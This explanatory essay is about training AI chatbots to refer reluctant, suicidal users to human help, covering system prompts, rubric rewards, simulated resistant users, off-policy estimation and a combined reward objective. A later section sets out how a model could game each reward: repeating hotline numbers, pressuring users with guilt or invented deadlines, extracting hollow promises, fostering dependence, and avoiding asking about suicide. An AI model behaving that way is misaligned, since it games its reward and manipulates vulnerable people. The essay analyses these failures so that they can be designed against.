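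Anthropic said in a December 2025 post that it trains Claude and also gives it a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before each conversation in the Claude app. One of Anthropic's tests checks, among other things, whether Claude offers resources over several turns without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 86% of the test's scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

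Another Anthropic test is even closer to the problem of a reluctant user. Anthropic took real conversations, some of which had gone badly, between users and older Claude models, and had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. An assistant that has already pushed a crisis line too hard needs to be able to change course in this way. Developers could train this ability directly, with examples that start just after the assistant has annoyed someone.

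A new model can also behave worse than the one before it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, and planned to address it in training for later models. A system prompt is quick to change, but it only protects people who use the company's own app, because other businesses that build products on the same model write their own instructions.

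### Rewards from a rubric

To train by imitation, someone has to write each ideal reply. *Reinforcement learning* only needs a score. The model writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, each reply's score is compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the score of reply i, r̄ is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread. Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the values of A are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely, with little change to the other two.

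The scores can come from people's preferences. Anthropic says it rewards Claude using both feedback from real people and data based on the company's ideas about Claude's character. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that training on human feedback tends to favour agreeable replies. When a user says "I'm not calling that", the most agreeable reply may be to drop the subject for good.

A rubric can correct for this by giving points for specific actions, as DistressBench does. But because DistressBench scores only the last reply, a model trained on it would learn to repeat the crisis number in every reply, since any reply could be the last. It would probably also learn to write long replies.

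Better criteria would depend on what has already happened. A rubric could reward giving the number only if the user doesn't have it yet, and after a refusal it could reward asking what puts the user off. It could penalize suggesting the same service again when nothing has changed. Even then, the rubric would rest on guesses about what works, and if those guesses are wrong, more training will make the model better at responses that don't work.

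### Simulated users who refuse

A model can learn to handle refusals by practising thousands of times on simulated users, which it can't do with suicidal people without risking harm. But language models are bad at playing users who refuse. *CAMI* (2025), which describes a counselling model that uses motivational interviewing, notes that simulated clients are often too compliant when developers create them with a simple prompt. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that many simulated clients go from resisting to cooperating within a few turns, which makes counselling models look better than they are.

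A simulated user who gives in too easily teaches a model to nag. Suppose, with invented figures, that each time the assistant repeats a helpline number, a simulated user has a 50% chance of agreeing to call. After four repetitions, 94% have agreed, so the model learns to keep repeating the number. Now suppose that each repetition persuades only 5% of the real users still in the chat and makes 20% of them leave. After four repetitions, 14% have agreed and 55% have left. A simulated user who never agrees gives the model nothing to learn from, because every reply earns the same score.

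To make refusals more realistic, developers give each simulated user a detailed profile. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, started with 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions. A language model summarised each client's current problem, older vulnerabilities, recent triggers, whatever keeps the problem going, and sources of strength. It then looked for places where the counsellor's words might provoke that client, and rewrote the client's next few replies to show one of five kinds of resistance, such as defensiveness or avoidance. Liu and colleagues used the results to train a simulator, ResistClient, which also learned to reason about the client's motives before each reply.

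Qin and colleagues based their simulator on the client's beliefs. The simulated client resists if the counsellor raises a sensitive topic in a way that confirms what the client already fears, and otherwise generally cooperates. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator may miss passive withdrawal. This is a serious gap for referral, because a real user can simply close the chat.

A user profile for practising referral would need to include why the person refuses human help, what could change their mind and when they would leave the conversation. For example, a profile could describe a woman whose last call to a crisis line ended with the police at her door. She mentions this only if the assistant asks what puts her off. She would rather text a friend, and she says "maybe" when she means no. If the assistant suggests a crisis line a second time without asking why she is reluctant, she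 starts giving one-word answers, and the third time she leaves. She becomes slightly more willing to use one if the assistant honestly explains when crisis lines send the police.

Developers would need hundreds of such profiles, covering every kind of refusal and including some people who can't be persuaded. They should also reserve some profiles for testing. Otherwise a model that has only learned the quirks of its practice partners could appear to have learned how to talk to people.

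### Checking whether simulated users are realistic

Researchers usually check a simulator's realism by asking experts. Liu and colleagues had professional counsellors rate the realism of four simulators from 0 to 3. ResistClient scored 2.39, and an older simulator called Patient-Ψ scored 1.87. ResistClient's clients cooperated in 61% of their replies, compared with 88% for Patient-Ψ. But Liu and colleagues don't report how often real clients cooperate, so 61% is not necessarily more realistic than 88%.

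*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) copies real behaviour more directly. Its simulator chooses each client action according to how often real clients with the same openness to change took it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, its simulated clients cooperated about as rarely as ResistClient's (62%), but the counsellors found them less realistic (2.01). Liu and colleagues call their behaviour repetitive.

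A simulated patient can sound real without resisting help the way a real patient would. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile and then talked to four simulators playing that patient. The *SimAI* simulator scored highest for authenticity (4.60 out of 5). But it scored only 3.63 for how much it challenged the counsellor, below the best of the other simulators (3.90), and less experienced raters found it more challenging than experts did. Clinicians who rated VERA-MH's simulated users similarly complained that users meant to be guarded often didn't seem so.

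The 810 simulated conversations that Becker's Behavioral Health reported on come from *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, SIM-VAIL, simulates 30 kinds of user by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Several of these users are relevant to referral. One presents serious distress as ordinary stress and invites the chatbot to agree that no help is needed. Another is lonely and gradually tries to make the chatbot their main support.

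Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, and another Claude model judged the replies. Concerning behaviour became more common as conversations went on, and newer chatbots generally did better, except for xAI's Grok models. The results also suggested that reducing one kind of harm can increase another, which is a reason not to train on a single score.

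Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how well the judge rates chatbots. Its risk scores correlated closely with those of a judge from OpenAI (0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). It could almost always tell replies that a model had written to be harmful from those written to be harmless, though real failures are usually less obvious. A psychiatrist on the team also reviewed a random 15% of the conversations. These checks don't establish that real people would say what the simulated users said.

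SIM-VAIL's users would also need changes before being used for training. They are instructed to test whether the chatbot goes along with something harmful, so they have no reason to be persuaded by a good reply, and the model would get little credit for giving one. SIM-VAIL was built as an audit, where this matters much less.

The best check would be to test whether simulated users predict what real users do. Researchers could take two reply styles they had already compared in a trial and see whether the style that made more real users leave also made more simulated users leave. None of these projects did this.

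### Experiments that reward a change in the client

Some researchers have trained counselling models on how the client responds, which is closer to measuring an outcome than scoring against a rubric is. Qin and colleagues split their counsellor into two models. One chooses from 15 strategies, such as reassurance, clarification or confrontation, and the other writes the reply. The first model earns a reward when the simulated client's emotions improve and when the session moves on to its next planned stage. A separate program also checks the client's emotions, to make the reward harder to exploit.

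Four therapists rated conversations in which simulated clients resisted. Reinforcement learning raised their rating of the model's strategies from about 3.3 to 4.2 out of 5. The therapists rated six specialised systems, and the one they rated highest also received the highest ratings of the six from an automated judge on most measures. Qin and colleagues say that the therapists' ratings directly contradict the judge's, which were higher for general models such as GPT-5.4, but the therapists did not rate GPT-5.4 as a counsellor.

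The researchers also criticise general models for avoiding resistance. These models mostly gave information and asked questions, and their clients kept cooperating. Avoiding resistance may sometimes be good. In the research on motivational interviewing, clients resisted less when counsellors stopped directing them. Avoiding resistance is a problem only if the model does it by never mentioning human help.

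*DeepSAGE* (2026) bases its reward on how relevant the counsellor's reply is, how much the client discloses, and how well the session progresses through the stages of cognitive behavioural therapy. Disclosure matters for a reluctant user, who may stop confiding after a clumsy referral. But rewarding disclosure could also train the model to keep the user confiding in it. Qin and colleagues also cite RLVER (2025), which uses emotion-based rewards, and RAPO (2026), which adjusts the model according to the other person's reactions.

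None of these experiments rewarded the model for getting a real user to contact human help. OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe doing so either, and it seems that nobody has tried it yet. A simulated client can report feeling better at the end of a session, but it cannot text a real sister or call a real crisis line.

### Learning from real outcomes

Training on real outcomes is difficult because there are so few. If 1,000 users refuse a referral, 41% answer a later question and 10% of those have contacted a human, the developer learns of only 41 contacts. Each report arrives days after the conversation and doesn't show which reply led to the contact. This is far too little data to teach a model how to write, but it might be enough to help it choose between a few approved strategies. A split like Qin and colleagues' would suit this, with real outcomes guiding the choice of strategy and clinicians'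 examples guiding the wording.

A company could also use old conversations to estimate how well a new strategy would work before trying it on anyone. Statisticians have long corrected surveys by giving extra weight to people who were unlikely to be included. The same idea, called *inverse-propensity weighting*, gives extra weight to replies that the old assistant rarely chose:

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

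V is the estimated share of users who would make contact under the new strategy, and n is the number of logged conversations. In conversation i, xᵢ is what the assistant knew about the user, aᵢ is the reply it chose, and rᵢ is 1 if the user made contact and 0 if not. μ is the probability that the old assistant would choose that reply for that user, and π is the probability that the new one would.

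Suppose that when a user refuses human help, an assistant either asks what puts them off or repeats the crisis number. It usually asks if the user has given a reason for refusing, and usually repeats the number if they haven't.

| User | Reply | Probability of that reply | Users | Made contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason | Asked | 80% | 400 | 80 |
| Gave a reason | Repeated the number | 20% | 100 | 15 |
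| Gave no reason | Asked | 20% | 100 | 5 |
| Gave no reason | Repeated the number | 80% | 400 | 20 |

Of the 500 users the assistant asked, 85 (17%) made contact, compared with 35 (7%) of the 500 who got the number again. This raw difference of ten percentage points may not all be due to asking, because the assistant mostly asked people who were already more open to help.

To estimate how many users would make contact if the assistant always asked, we divide each contact that followed a question by the probability that the assistant would ask it. The 80 contacts become 80 / 0.8 = 100, and the five become 5 / 0.2 = 25. That makes 125 contacts among 1,000 users, or 12.5%. The same calculation for always repeating the number gives 15 / 0.2 + 20 / 0.8 = 100 contacts, or 10%. In this example, asking raises the contact rate by only 2.5 percentage points, and the whole increase comes from users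 who gave a reason.

This works only if the assistant recorded the probabilities and sometimes used each reply with each kind of user. If it had asked only 1% of the users who gave no reason, or five people, one extra contact among them would count as 100 and raise the estimate by ten percentage points. Long conversations make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. If the new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the ten choices in a conversation, that conversation gets a weight of 1,024. The method is also hard to apply to exact wording, because a model hardly ever writes the same long reply twice.

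Missing answers need a separate weight. If a certain kind of user answers the follow-up question only 20% of the time, each answer from that group can count five times. This assumes that users in the group who answer are like those who don't. If people stay silent because the assistant drove them away, weights based on the log can't correct the estimate. A company should therefore use old conversations to choose promising strategies, then compare them in a randomised trial before adopting one. It should leave people in immediate danger out of both the experiment and the trial.

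### How a model could game each reward

Reinforcement learning finds whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it. The easiest rewards to collect are also easy to exploit.

If the reward counts referrals, a model scores highest by putting a hotline number in every reply. The chatbot that frustrated R52 would have scored highly under that reward.

Training a model to maximize clicks on a link to a crisis service encourages it to pressure users, for example with guilt or an invented deadline. A click also doesn't mean the user reached anyone, because they can close the page before anyone answers.

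Rewarding a model for users' stated intentions encourages promises that users don't mean. A tired user may agree to call just to drop the subject. Crisis line callers in Mishara and Daigle's study kept only about half of their agreements, even though the helpers had no reward for getting a promise. A model trained to collect promises would get better at eliciting the ones that are easiest to make, which are probably also the ones people break.

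Scoring a model by the share of referred users who contact a human rewards it for referring only people who are already willing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are willing, and 60% of them make contact after a referral, compared with 10% of the other 900. If the model refers everyone, 150 people reach a human, which is 15% of those referred. If it refers only the willing users, the rate rises to 60%, but only 60 people reach a human.

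Rewarding a model for time in the chat encourages it to keep the user there. It could do this by being warm and attentive, always asking another question, and never mentioning people who could help, such as the user's sister. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a company's goals of keeping conversations going and being liked can conflict with what is safest for the user.

### A combined objective

A better reward would count contact with a human among everyone in crisis, and subtract something for each user the assistant drives away:

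J = (1/N) × Σ (Cᵢ − λLᵢ)

N is the number of users in crisis, whether or not the assistant referred them. C is 1 if the user reached any human help within two weeks, including a friend or relative, and 0 if not. L is 1 if the user reached nobody and also stopped confiding in the assistant. λ weights the harm of losing a user against the benefit of one reaching help.

The choice of λ can decide which style of reply scores higher. Suppose we test two styles on 1,000 users each. A pushy style leads 120 to human help and loses 300, while a gentler style leads 100 to help and loses 50. The pushy style scores higher if λ is below 0.08, and the gentler one if it is above. So the gentler style scores higher even if losing someone is only a tenth as bad as reaching help is good. Choosing λ is a value judgement, and clinicians and people who have been suicidal should help to make it.

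Honesty and consent should be constraints, not factors to weigh in the score. If a lie only lowered the score, the model could still gain by lying whenever the lie led enough users to contact a service. A reply should therefore earn no reward if it misstates what a service does, manipulates the user, or makes support depend on accepting a referral, even if the user then calls. The assistant must also not contact anybody or share what the user said without permission, except in the narrow set of emergencies that the company has explained in advance.

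The table tests this objective against the five failures.

| Failure | Why it no longer pays | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the hotline number | A referral earns nothing unless the user reaches someone, and it costs points if they leave | The model may stop giving the number to people who need it |
| Pressing for clicks | A click is not contact, and the constraints rule out guilt and false deadlines | Subtle pressure may get past the judge |
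| Collecting hollow promises | A promise earns nothing until the user acts on it | Users may say they called when they didn't |
| Referring only the willing | Reluctant users stay in the average | The model may still put most of its effort into users who are easy to persuade |
| Keeping the user in the chat | Time earns nothing | The model may keep users attached so that they don't count as lost |

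The danger in the last row comes from the objective. If L counted everyone who stopped using the assistant, the model could lower L by making people dependent. The company should therefore base L mainly on whether people would tell the assistant if the thoughts came back, rather than on how often they use it. Someone who no longer needs the assistant would then not count as lost. People who leave without answering are harder to classify, so the company should check whether its preferred strategy changes when it counts them as lost.

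The model might also influence who counts as being in crisis. If N included only users who said plainly that they were suicidal, an assistant could improve its average by never asking about suicide. A separate program should decide who belongs in N from what the user wrote before the assistant could steer the conversation. That would still miss people who reveal suicidal thoughts only when asked, so the company should also require the assistant to ask directly when it sees warning signs.

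Finally, contact is only a proxy for being better off. A model could raise J by sending everyone to a crisis line, including people who only wanted to talk about a bad week, and callers in danger would then wait longer. Crisis services should therefore be able to tell the company when its referrals are unsuitable. No formula will rule out every way of earning reward without helping the user, so people need to read a random sample of the conversations that earned the highest rewards, where this problem is most likely to show up.
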